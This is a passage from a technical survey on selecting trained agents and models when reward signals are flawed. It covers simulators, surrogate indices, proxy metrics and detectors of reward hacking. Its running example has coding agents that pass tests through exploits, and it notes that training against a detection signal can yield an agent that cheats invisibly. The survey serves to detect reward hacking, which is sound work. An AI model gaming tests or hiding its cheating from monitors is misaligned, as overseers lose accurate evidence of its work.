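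These video systems also need a judge, usually another model, to decide whether the robot succeeded. The judge's mistakes are errors in the reward. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) measures them separately by testing its judge on 1,000 runs whose outcomes are known. A combined test can produce excellent results without showing where the errors are. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.97 with a leaderboard of eight policies on real robots, but *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that models with accurate success rates could still misrepresent which failures occurred and when.

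General guarantees are weak. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that Skalse and colleagues' guarantee of an unhackable proxy for finite pools has no counterpart for simulators. What it can guarantee is a limit on large reversals over short tasks. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what happens next, and let each step earn between 0 and 1. Reality and the simulator cannot favour opposite candidates by more than ε each as long as the effective number of steps, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

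H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. Raising H to 101 steps requires a simulator a hundred times more accurate, with δ = 0.0001.

### Good correlation and a poor winner

The simulator ranked about 90% of policy pairs correctly for the walking robot and 98% for the running robot. The researchers then drew smaller pools from the 45 policies and picked the policy with the highest simulated score from each pool. For the walker, average normalised regret rose from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32. This is the optimizer's curse again, with simulator error in place of noise. For the runner, regret was tiny and fell as the pool grew.

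The paper's remedy, RAVEL, uses the simulator to decide which candidates to compare but eliminates them only on real outcomes:

1. Rank all the candidates by their simulated scores.
2. Take a leading candidate and a challenger, and run both in the real environment from the same fresh starting conditions.
3. For each, subtract the simulated result from the real one. The average difference between these two errors, added to the simulated gap, gives a corrected gap.
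4. Eliminate a candidate only if another's corrected lead exceeds a margin of error.
5. Repeat until one candidate is left or the budget runs out.

After n paired runs, the margin is

B √(2 log(2K(K − 1)N/δ) / n)

where K is the number of candidates, N the most runs allowed per pair, B the largest possible difference between the two errors, and δ now the permitted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, RAVEL never eliminates the best candidate, however bad the simulator is. If the developer drops some candidates on their simulated scores alone, the guarantee covers only those that remain.

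The table shows the normalised regret for RAVEL and for successive halving. Successive halving doesn't use the simulator. It tries every candidate a few times and repeatedly drops the worse half.

| Task and method | No real runs | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, RAVEL | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Walker, successive halving | – | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Runner, RAVEL | 0.0004 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.0001 |
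| Runner, successive halving | – | 0.0144 | 0.0048 | 0.0014 |

RAVEL helped most when real runs were scarce and the choice based on the simulator alone was poor. For the runner, a few real runs made the choice slightly worse, presumably because they added noise to an almost perfect ranking. The margins were so conservative that, even with the largest budget, RAVEL could certify a winner in only 13% of cases for the runner and in none for the walker.

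Pairing the runs was meant to reduce noise, assuming the simulator would make similar errors for two candidates that started in the same position. The correlation between those errors was only 0.007 for the runner and 0.090 for the walker. The two candidates soon end up in different situations during the 500 steps, and the simulator makes different errors in those situations.

The researchers also trained ten policies per task a little further inside the fixed simulator. Average real returns fell by 22 points for the runner and 29 for the walker, but simulated returns fell by only 5 and 17. One policy's real return dropped from 329 to 150 while its simulated return rose from 372 to 373. The policies had mostly become worse in ways the simulator largely failed to capture, rather than finding ways to raise their simulated scores. A check with two or four real runs never detected the decline.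 A simulator that ranks existing candidates well may thus fail on candidates trained inside it. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), which studies models that replace experiments in design, similarly concludes that a model's accuracy is no basis for trusting it and that audits must imitate deployment.

RAVEL's real runs recorded the environment's reward, so these results also concern only simulator error. With the four coding agents, real runs scored by the visible tests would lower C's score from 0.90 to 0.50 and leave B as the winner. If reviewers instead judged whether each change repaired the fault, the same correction would also remove the proxy bias, and A would win. But if the guarantee is allowed a 5% chance of failure, reviewing 8 tasks per agent leaves a margin of ±2.9 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. Eliminating B would take about 1,900 reviewed tasks per agent, and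 eliminating D about 20,000.

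## Substituting a measurable surrogate for the true outcome

Surrogate methods are meant to predict the true outcome, whereas off-policy estimators and simulators predict the logged reward and so reproduce its bias. The developer needs past cases in which the true outcome eventually became known, and uses them to estimate how an early measurement (the surrogate) relates to that outcome. The developer then takes the same measurement for each candidate and converts it into a predicted outcome.

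Medical researchers developed surrogate outcomes because patients' survival can take years to observe. A cancer trial may instead measure whether a drug shrinks tumours. Economists have the same problem with job training and schooling, whose effects on earnings appear slowly.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They use two datasets. The historical one contains the surrogates S, background facts X and the true outcome Y. The experimental one contains S and X for cases that received different treatments, but not yet Y. For a developer, the treatments are the candidates and the cases are tasks. The index is

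m(s, x) = average of Y over historical cases with S = s and X = x

If the developer assigns tasks to candidates at random, then

estimated value of a candidate = average of m(S, X) over the tasks it handled

The estimate is correct under three conditions:

- *Unconfounded assignment.* Among tasks with the same X, nothing that affects the results influences which candidate gets which task. Random assignment guarantees this.
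- *Surrogacy.* Among tasks with the same S and X, knowing which candidate did the work gives no further information about Y. In causal terms, the choice of candidate affects the true outcome only through the surrogate. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this condition in 1989.
- *Comparability.* Y has the same distribution, given S and X, in the historical data as in the experiment.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the surrogacy condition can fail even when the whole effect passes through the surrogate, if something unrecorded influences both S and Y. For example, people with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year. An index fitted on their records attributes later use that free time caused to this week's use, so it overstates the benefit of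 any change that raises use. In the worst case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a change raises the surrogate and lowers the outcome, although the two are positively correlated in the historical data.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job training programme with nine years of employment records. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and fitted the index on three other sites. Using six quarters of early data, the index gave an estimate close to the measured nine-year effect, with a standard error 35% smaller. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in the outcome that the surrogates cannot predict. The smaller standard error can mislead, because it does not account for the bias that arises if one of the index's conditions fails.

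### When the index ranks candidates correctly

Yang, Eckles and colleagues extend the result from treatment effects to policies in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020). They prove that under the same three conditions, every policy's average index equals its true value, so ranking the pool by average index gives the correct order and identifies the best policy.

To choose the best policy, it is enough for the index to rank any two actions correctly for each kind of user. An index that overstates every difference by half still leads to the right choice. When the index ranks two actions in the wrong order, the affected users lose the difference in true value between the two actions.

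Yang and colleagues applied the method to discounts for digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe*. They used six months of payments and reading to predict three-year revenue. In an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, the policy learned from predicted revenue did about as well as one learned from the revenue that later came in. This comparison had little statistical power, but it ruled out large losses. The researchers estimate that, across two experiments, their approach earned the newspaper $4–5 million more over three years than its existing practice would have.

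### How reward hacking breaks the condition

Suppose the developer of the four coding agents uses passed tests as the surrogate, and reviewers have since established which of the older agent's repairs were genuine. That agent used exploits on 1% of tasks. Of every 1,000 tasks, it passed the tests on about 655 and genuinely repaired 645, so 98.5% of its passes were genuine. The index therefore counts a pass as 0.985 and a failure as 0.

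| Agent | Share of tasks passed | Surrogate index | True value | Share of passes that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 100% |
| B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 65% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 100% |
| D | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 88% |

The index is almost exactly right for the honest agents, but it ranks B first. Surrogacy fails because a pass by B is much less likely to be genuine than a pass by A. Reward hacking always has this effect because it raises the surrogate without the outcome that used to accompany it.

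Newer historical data would not solve the problem. The index puts B ahead of A by 0.06 when B is actually behind by 0.24, an error of 0.30. Athey and colleagues give formulas that divide such an error between failed surrogacy and failed comparability. If A and B each handle half of the tasks, failed surrogacy accounts for 0.29 and failed comparability for 0.01. An index refitted on an equal mixture of A's and B's own work would value every pass at 0.82 and would still score B above A, at 0.70 to 0.66.

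The data used to build the index cannot reveal the error either. Athey and colleagues prove that their conditions have no testable implications when one dataset lacks the outcome and the other does not record the treatment. They also show that if comparability holds and the choice of agent changes the expected outcome by at most c among tasks with the same surrogate, the true gap is within k × c of the index gap. Here k is at most 1, and it is close to 1 when the surrogate barely distinguishes the agents. For A and B, k is 0.99, so B's index lead of 0.06 guarantees that B is better only if c is about 0.06 or less, but the agents' expected outcomes differ by 0.35 on passed tasks.

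### Adding surrogates and checking the index

Using more surrogates can improve the prediction. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that predicts purchases from clicks on informative advertisements. It will overrate a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website should reduce the error, because visitors who came for the clickbait soon leave.

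For the coding agents, the developer might also record whether a change mentions the tests by name. If honest repairs never do and half of all exploits do, the index counts a passing change that names the tests as 0 and any other passing change as 0.992. The scores become 0.79 for A, 0.76 for D, 0.70 for B and 0.50 for C, which is the correct order. For A to come first, only slightly more than 20% of B's and D's exploits need to name the tests. But training against this sign could produce an agent that cheats without showing it, as happened with the monitored puzzle-solving model described earlier.

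A developer who can obtain some true outcomes for each candidate can test the index. Landesberg and Narayan fit an index on one language model's answers and then check whether the average of Y − m(S, X) is zero for each new model. They recommend obtaining 50 to 200 true outcomes per model. In their experiment, three candidates passed this check and a deliberately unhelpful one failed. The index was too high by 0.31 for the unhelpful model, on a scale from 0 to 1, though that model still ranked last. In a separate test on programming tasks, an index built on GPT-4o-mini's grades of its own work was too high by 0.065.

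Among the coding agents, the average difference is −0.29 for B and −0.09 for D. Reviewing fifty tasks would almost always detect the difference for B, but would detect it for D only about half the time. The check also compares only averages, so an index that overrates some kinds of work and underrates others can pass.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Companies with many past A/B tests can learn about a proxy in another way, by asking whether the changes that raised it also raised the long-term outcome. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

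quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment, because a larger experiment has less noise. Suppose expert ratings have r = 0.9 but a noise variance eight times the variance of their true effects, while test passes have r = 0.5 and a noise variance one quarter of the variance of their true effects. The ratings have a quality of 0.30 and the test passes 0.45. With 100 times as much data, the ratings rise to 0.87 and the test passes to 0.50, so the ratings become the better proxy.

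Estimating r is difficult because the measured effects on the proxy and the outcome share noise. If one group in an experiment has more active users by chance, both will look better in that group. In a simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects had a correlation of 0.2 and the noise had a correlation of 0.7. With their settings, the measured effects would have a correlation of about 0.53. Their method fits a statistical model that separates true effects from noise, then finds the weighted combination of proxies with the highest quality for the planned experiment size.

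They tested the method on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. The combined proxy had a quality of 0.30 on tests held out from the fitting, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. If true effects are normally distributed around zero, as they approximately were here, a quality of 0.30 means the proxy's effect has the right sign about 60% of the time. That figure includes many changes whose true effects were tiny.

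Simple surrogates can lead to decisions similar to those based on the long-term outcome. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of an outcome at Netflix to predict its value at day 63. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. However, the surrogate identified only 79% of the changes that the 63-day results would have supported launching in one analysis, and 65% in another. Overall agreement can be much higher than these figures if most changes have no significant effect at either date.

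### Whether the past contained hackers

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the effects in a new experiment come from the same distribution as those in past ones. They call this a strong assumption, although they found no significant evidence against it in their data. For trained agents, the assumption requires new candidates to hack about as often, and in about the same ways, as the old ones.

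If all past agents had used honest mixtures of careful and quick repairs, their pass rates would have equalled their true values, and the tests would have a perfect record as a proxy. If the past agents had been A, B and D from the four coding agents, the correlation between pass rate and true value would have been −1. A perfect record may therefore mean only that no earlier agent exploited the tests.

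Adopting a proxy can change the candidates it is used to judge. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. One described a company that finds a correlation between users' activity at 7 days and at 60 days, then starts sending notifications every 7 days. Activity at day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity at day 60. The experts generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for the same kind of experiment it was learned from. For example, an index learned from notification experiments could be very misleading about a change to a ranking algorithm.

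The experts thought short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. The exceptions often involved the quality of content, which is also where a system can most easily gain attention in ways that are bad for its users. For a random group of users, Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including one against clickbait, to rank posts. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. Such reversals may be more common with trained agents than with ordinary product changes, because training searches much harder for ways to raise a score.

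Companies' records also contain too few failures. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams stop obviously harmful experiments early, so they have less long-term evidence about harmful changes than about beneficial ones. A hacking agent that people catch quickly would also leave little long-term evidence. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, which protected users but left no record of how the update's early ratings related to their welfare a year later.

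### A diagnostic protocol for delayed outcomes

Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, propose a set of checks for choosing a proxy reward and a type of policy when the true outcome arrives weeks later. Their case is a system that picks one of several phone notifications for each user and learns from the responses. The company wants purchases or bookings, but the system has to learn from something faster. The checks use a log in which the system chose messages at random:

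1. *Alignment.* Check whether messages with a higher average proxy also have a higher average true outcome. A correlation across individual users is not enough.
2. *Tool fit.* Check whether choosing a message for each user beats sending everyone the best single message.
3. *Learnability.* Replay the log step by step to see how fast a system would learn from the proxy.
4. *Sound estimates.* Use a doubly robust estimator with correctly computed error ranges, and check whether the log is large enough to detect a plausible gain.
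5. *Delay.* Add up the wait for the proxy, the time needed to enrol users and the wait for the true outcome.

Lee and colleagues first tested the checks on synthetic data with known answers. The main set-up had five messages and five kinds of user. The right message for a user succeeded 40% of the time, and any other message 15%. Sending everyone the same message did no better than choosing at random, while matching messages to users doubled the success rate. The protocol estimated the gain from matching at 104%, close to the true gain of 100%.

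In a test of the alignment check, five messages were assigned true success rates from 10% to 30%, and the proxy was given a bias that was largest for the worst message. The proxy's correlation with the true outcome was still 0.77 across individual users, but it was −1 across messages. A policy that maximised the proxy therefore chose the worst message, whose 10% success rate was half that of a random choice.

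Other tests exposed errors in the usual estimates. Two proxies that favoured the same policy looked equally good in a single estimate from the whole log, but a system learned much more slowly from the proxy available for only 10% of events. In another test, a personalised policy beat random choice by 11.6% even though users did not differ in which message suited them, because it had learned which messages were better for everyone.

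The alignment check can miss a harmful proxy. Lee and colleagues also used a public dataset of forest types, with a classifier's confidence as the proxy and correct classification as the true outcome. They trained the classifier to give increasing weight to rare types. At a middle setting, the policy that followed the proxy was 27% less accurate than always guessing the most common type, but the correlation between proxy and outcome across types was still +0.21. The correlation turned negative only at stronger settings. Lee and colleagues treat a clearly negative correlation as a reason to stop, and any other result only as permission to run a live test.

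In Lee and colleagues' real deployment, the existing same-day proxy had a correlation of about −0.8 with purchases and bookings across five messages. This is weak evidence, because about 7% of random orderings of five items give a correlation at least that negative. In a later deployment that used a proxy chosen with the protocol, the trained policy beat random assignment by 43% in one group of users, but the overall business result showed no gain. Lee and colleagues attribute this to messages that hardly differed for most users. They did not compare the new proxy with the old one in a randomised experiment.

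The proxy would pass the alignment check on the four coding agents, but only because C's poor results make the correlation positive. Without C, the proxy would fail, and the check would keep the developer from choosing by pass rate. The check requires the true outcomes of each agent's own work. A newly trained agent has none yet, so the check can only show whether the proxy ranked earlier agents correctly.

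## Selection without validation data: training signals and distance from a trusted agent

A surrogate index needs past cases in which the true outcome became known. A developer without such cases still has the records of each training run, and perhaps an older agent that people have already checked. Both are easy to use because they need no new labels.

### What a training record leaves out

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a program, the verifier, marks each answer right or wrong. The paper shows that a monitor gains no advantage in detecting hacks even from a record of every prompt, answer and mark in a training run, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

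The argument compares worlds that differ only in which accepted answers are correct. The verifier gives the same marks in each world, so training leaves the same record, and any calculation on that record gives the same result. In the four coding agents example, B's training log would be the same if its exploits were a valid new way to fix bugs. To choose between agents from their logs, a developer has to add an assumption, such as that hacking looks unusual or begins suddenly.

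Choosing by the final training reward adds no such assumption. If training rewarded passed tests, B finishes with 0.86 and A with 0.80. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed in which researchers know the true reward, shows that a training reward can hide a lack of real improvement. When cheating began, the true reward levelled off in two of the models and fell in two others.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) looks for sudden changes instead. One of its detectors computes ten statistics of the reward, such as its variance, its trend and the number of jumps larger than three standard deviations, and flags unusual combinations. This suits an agent that tampers with the reward calculation and suddenly earns impossible scores. It is less suitable for B, because if B's exploits grew slowly from none to 30% of tasks, its pass rate would rise by only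 6 points over the whole period.

### Loss and value estimates

Loss, the quantity that training minimises, is an unreliable guide even without reward hacking. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 runs in which language models learned from example answers. The best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points of accuracy, so the choice of checkpoint mattered. But the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out examples was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last checkpoint. On 60 of the runs, all in mathematics, choosing by accuracy on about 300 held-out questions beat the last checkpoint by 0.01 points (95% interval −0.33 to 0.35). The last checkpoint is thus hard to improve on in this kind of training. It is a riskier default in reinforcement learning, where the true reward may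 have peaked long before.

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared training loss with an outside evaluation as signs of reward hacking. They simulated a computing service that trains models for many customers. Quality peaked and then declined in 60% of the runs that learned from human preferences and kept rising in the rest, but training loss fell and levelled off the same way in both groups. One rule stopped a run when its loss had almost stopped improving, and another stopped it when its evaluation score had fallen twice in a row.

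| Rule | Stopped runs that were hacking | Hacking runs caught | Other runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss has levelled off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Evaluation score fell twice | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every preference-trained run halfway | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

A run stopped by the loss rule was no more likely to be hacking than one stopped by the rule that ignores all evidence. This result follows from how the researchers built the simulator, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is. The evaluation rule's success also depends on a score that falls when quality falls. For the coding agents, a score based on the visible tests would keep rising as exploits became more frequent.

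Value estimates are already available after training, but as the earlier comparisons showed, they overrate policies that exploit their errors. Researchers have also tried ranking agents by the Bellman error of their value functions, but many abandoned the idea after poor results. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) identified when this method should succeed and introduced a more accurate estimator, which did well on Atari games and other tasks with a fixed list of actions. However, even a perfect value function for B would still predict 0.86, because it predicts return under the training reward rather than the true objective.

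### Predicting when hacking takes over

If hacking spreads during training, a developer could try to pick a checkpoint from before it becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. They recorded 325 training runs of small Qwen models on programming problems with a known loophole. A model's hacking rate before training did not determine when onset occurred. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach onset than models that hacked less, and repeated runs of the same training recipe reached it at different times.

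Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, gives each training problem separate probabilities that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else. At each step, it draws a batch of attempts, then multiplies and shifts the probabilities according to the outcomes. An outcome on one problem can also change the probabilities on others. They fitted these rules to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of eight new recipes for a model with 4 billion.

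| Prediction from | Typical error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator also helped to find an order of training problems that delayed the onset by 96.6%. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made the onset earlier, as did making more attempts per problem. The method needs a detector to label hacks in the reference runs, so it predicts only hacking that the developer can already recognise. The onset threshold is also high for someone choosing an agent to deploy, since B exploits on 30% of its tasks and would still count as a checkpoint from before the onset.

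*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that estimates when reward hacking began in a finished run. The system reads the run's prompts, answers, grading criteria and proxy scores, but not the true reward. On six runs it dated the onset more accurately than general-purpose coding agents, which often detected the hacking but dated it too early or too late. This result is consistent with the limit on training records, because a language model that reads the answers can also use what it already knows about good work.

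### Rewards on the most uncertain questions

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, assume that the best checkpoint is the one that does well on the questions it finds hardest. They measure difficulty by the model's own uncertainty. For an answer of T tokens,

uncertainty = −(1/T) Σ log(probability the model gave to each token)

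The method scores a checkpoint from the log alone:

1. Take all the questions from the last 100 training steps before the checkpoint.
2. For each question, average the uncertainty and the reward over the eight answers that the model gave in training.
3. Keep the few per cent of questions with the highest uncertainty.
4. The checkpoint's score is the average reward on those questions.

Each step used eight questions, so the window held 800. For the weakest of the three models, the researchers kept 3% of those questions when training on a set of school mathematics problems, so the score is based on 24 questions.

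They trained models with up to about a billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, saved 10 checkpoints per run, and tested the chosen checkpoints on four benchmarks. The method had the best or joint-best result in 20 of the 36 combinations of model, training set and benchmark. Averaging the reported accuracies over all 36 gives the following.

| Checkpoint chosen by | Average accuracy |
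|---|---|
| Reward on the most uncertain questions | 19.9% |
| Taking the last checkpoint | 18.7% |
| Reward on separate validation questions | 18.5% |
| Reward on all recent training questions | 18.4% |

About 60% of the method's lead over the last checkpoint comes from one benchmark, a school competition with only 50 problems. The method also used some validation data, since Nguyen and colleagues used accuracy on one of the four benchmarks to choose what percentage of questions to keep. They report that fixed values of 3% for weak models and 10% for strong ones work nearly as well.

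If the pool contains hackers, concentrating on hard questions could make selection worse, because exploits raise scores most on hard tasks. If careful repairs passed only 40% of the time on the most uncertain tasks, and B still exploited on 30% of them, B's lead over A would grow from 6 points to 18. The lead might instead disappear if B writes its exploits so confidently that those tasks never count as uncertain. The experiments compared checkpoints by accuracy on mathematics problems and did not check for exploits, so they do not settle this.

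### Outliers inside a reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, assume that hacked answers are unusual and search for them inside the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each answer into a list of 128 or 256 numbers to filter out irrelevant features such as length. InfoRM is trained to make this list predict which answer people prefer, with a penalty for any other information the list keeps about the text.

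The indicator then compares a trained model with the model from which its reinforcement learning started:

1. Run both models' answers through InfoRM and collect the lists of numbers.
2. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the starting model's lists. For each list s from the trained model, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This measures how far s lies from the mean, counting a given gap as larger in directions where the starting model's answers vary little.
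3. If the starting model's lists are normally distributed, d² for an ordinary answer follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are numbers in the list. Flag an answer if a value that large would occur less than 1% of the time. With 128 numbers the average is 128 and the cut-off is about 168.
4. Report the share of flagged answers, the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

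A model that still answers like the starting model should have a MOP of about 1%. In tests with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply later, as answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked appeared far from the rest. Hacked answers also stood out on all 15 datasets that Miao and colleagues examined. Stopping training when MOP rose gave a better model than either training to the end or training with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. MOP was also useful for choosing settings. It stopped rising once the compression strength reached 0.1, which also gave the best win rate.

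The result depends on InfoRM's compression, since outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Even InfoRM matched human preferences on only 73% to 74% of the pairs in its own test sets, so it captures those preferences only roughly. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off the subject, but the criteria did not include flattery of the kind that spoiled the GPT-4o update.

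If every exploit by the coding agents were an outlier, MOP would be about 31% for B, 11% for D and 1% for A and C. The developer could discard B and D, then choose A over C by score. If the reward model did not distinguish exploits from careful repairs, all four agents would have a MOP near 1% and the developer would choose B by score. A sound but unfamiliar repair method would raise MOP just as an outlying exploit would.

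### Limits on divergence from the starting model

KL divergence, described earlier, is the most common measure of how far training has moved a language model. A developer can use it to select an agent by choosing the highest-scoring candidate whose divergence stays below a limit.

Suppose all four coding agents started from the older agent in the log, which was careful on 50% of tasks, quick on 49% and used exploits on 1%. Their KL divergences from it are 0.69 for A, 0.71 for C, 0.76 for D and 1.26 for B. A limit of 1 excludes B and selects D, with a regret of 0.08. Any limit between 0.69 and 0.76 selects A, and a lower limit excludes all four. Nothing in the training record identifies that range. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted would locate the best divergence, but fitting them requires the true reward.

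Wang and colleagues point out that a model that writes text can learn an exploit, such as a sycophantic tone, while diverging very little from the starting model. Suppose the starting model opens 5% of its answers with a compliment, and training makes it do so every time but changes nothing else. The divergence is log 20, or about 3, however long the answer is. A real improvement that slightly shifts word choice throughout, adding 0.02 per token, produces a divergence of 10 over 500 tokens. A limit of 5 would therefore accept the sycophantic model and reject the improved one.

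### Nine flawed rewards

The idea of comparing candidates with a trusted agent comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), a study of how reward hacking grows with capability. The researchers built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a highway, setting restrictions during a pandemic, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. They trained agents on each proxy, varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward.

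| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger agents | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
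| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

In the traffic task that rewards speed, smaller agents merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars a little. Above a certain size, the agents stopped on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck. The pandemic agents changed less dramatically. Larger ones imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of infection. This kept both infections and average restrictions low but would have been politically damaging.

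Pan and colleagues call these sudden shifts phase transitions. They matter for selection because developers can't predict them from a trend across smaller agents. A developer who had checked three sizes of traffic agent and found that speed and commuting times improved together could still be badly wrong about the fourth. Checking the correlation between the two rewards wouldn't have helped much either, because it was positive in every setting except one traffic task and hacking still occurred.

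Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. In Riverraid, larger agents did no worse on the true reward, but longer training eventually lowered it, after a period in which both the proxy and true rewards rose. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy roughly unchanged.

### Detecting a hacker by its distance from a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues then asked whether a detector could find the problematic agents without seeing the true reward. They gave it a small or medium-sized agent as the trusted policy. One of the researchers used the true rewards to label the other agents acceptable or problematic, leaving out the unclear cases.

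The detector runs a candidate in the simulator. At regular steps it takes the situation the candidate has reached and compares the candidate's probabilities for each action, p(a), with those of the trusted policy in the same situation, q(a). One measure of the gap is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues use in its squared form:

distance = ½ Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))² = 1 − Σ √(p(a) q(a))

The first measure is 0 when the two policies agree completely and 1 when they have no action in common. The other, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the two policies' KL divergences from their midpoint. The candidate's anomaly score is either the mean or the range of these distances over the run.

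The last three columns give the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic agent gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Task | Agents | Problematic | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, measured too narrowly | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
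| Merge, wrong quantity | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, wrong quantity | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The range worked best where the proxy measured the wrong quantity, and the mean worked best elsewhere, but a developer would have to know the kind of flaw to choose between them. The pools of agents are also small. The bottleneck task has nine problematic agents and three acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs, so 88.9% means that 24 pairs were in the right order.

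Pan and colleagues also report F-1 scores, which combine the share of flagged agents that are problematic with the share of problematic agents that are flagged. On the first task, all three detectors reach 0.824 at their best threshold, the same score a detector would get by flagging all 10 agents.

### The four coding agents

Let the older agent from the log be the trusted one. The table gives each candidate's distance from it.

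| Agent | Hellinger distance | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.293 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.298 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.300 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.354 | 0.56 |

B stands out by its distance, but D lies between the two honest agents, so distance does not distinguish it from them. A developer who discarded B for its distance and then chose by score would deploy D.

A has the smallest distance only because the trusted agent was careful slightly more often than it was quick. If the trusted agent had been careful on 49% of tasks and quick on 50%, C, the worst agent in the pool, would have the smallest distance, at 0.293. Distance measures how much an agent has changed, whether or not the change is good, and both A and C changed a great deal by settling on a single way of working. It therefore penalises real improvement too. An agent that works exactly like B, except that the rare action it has learned to use on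 30% of tasks is a sound new technique, would also have a distance of 0.354. Only a copy of the trusted agent, with a true value of 0.645, has a distance of zero.

These figures also assume that the detector can distinguish the three actions. Suppose it only measures whether a change is long or short, and quick repairs and exploits are both short. The distances are then 0.02 for B, 0.11 for D and 0.29 for A and C. B looks most like the trusted agent because it has replaced one kind of short change with another. Comparing exact text has the opposite problem, as it does in importance sampling, because agents that do the same thing in different words appear far apart.

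### Comparing situations as well as actions

*Correlated Proxies* uses several of the same simulated settings and finds another weakness in comparing actions. In its version of the insulin task, the true objective is the patient's health, while the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. An agent can give only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, so that each difference looks harmless, while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

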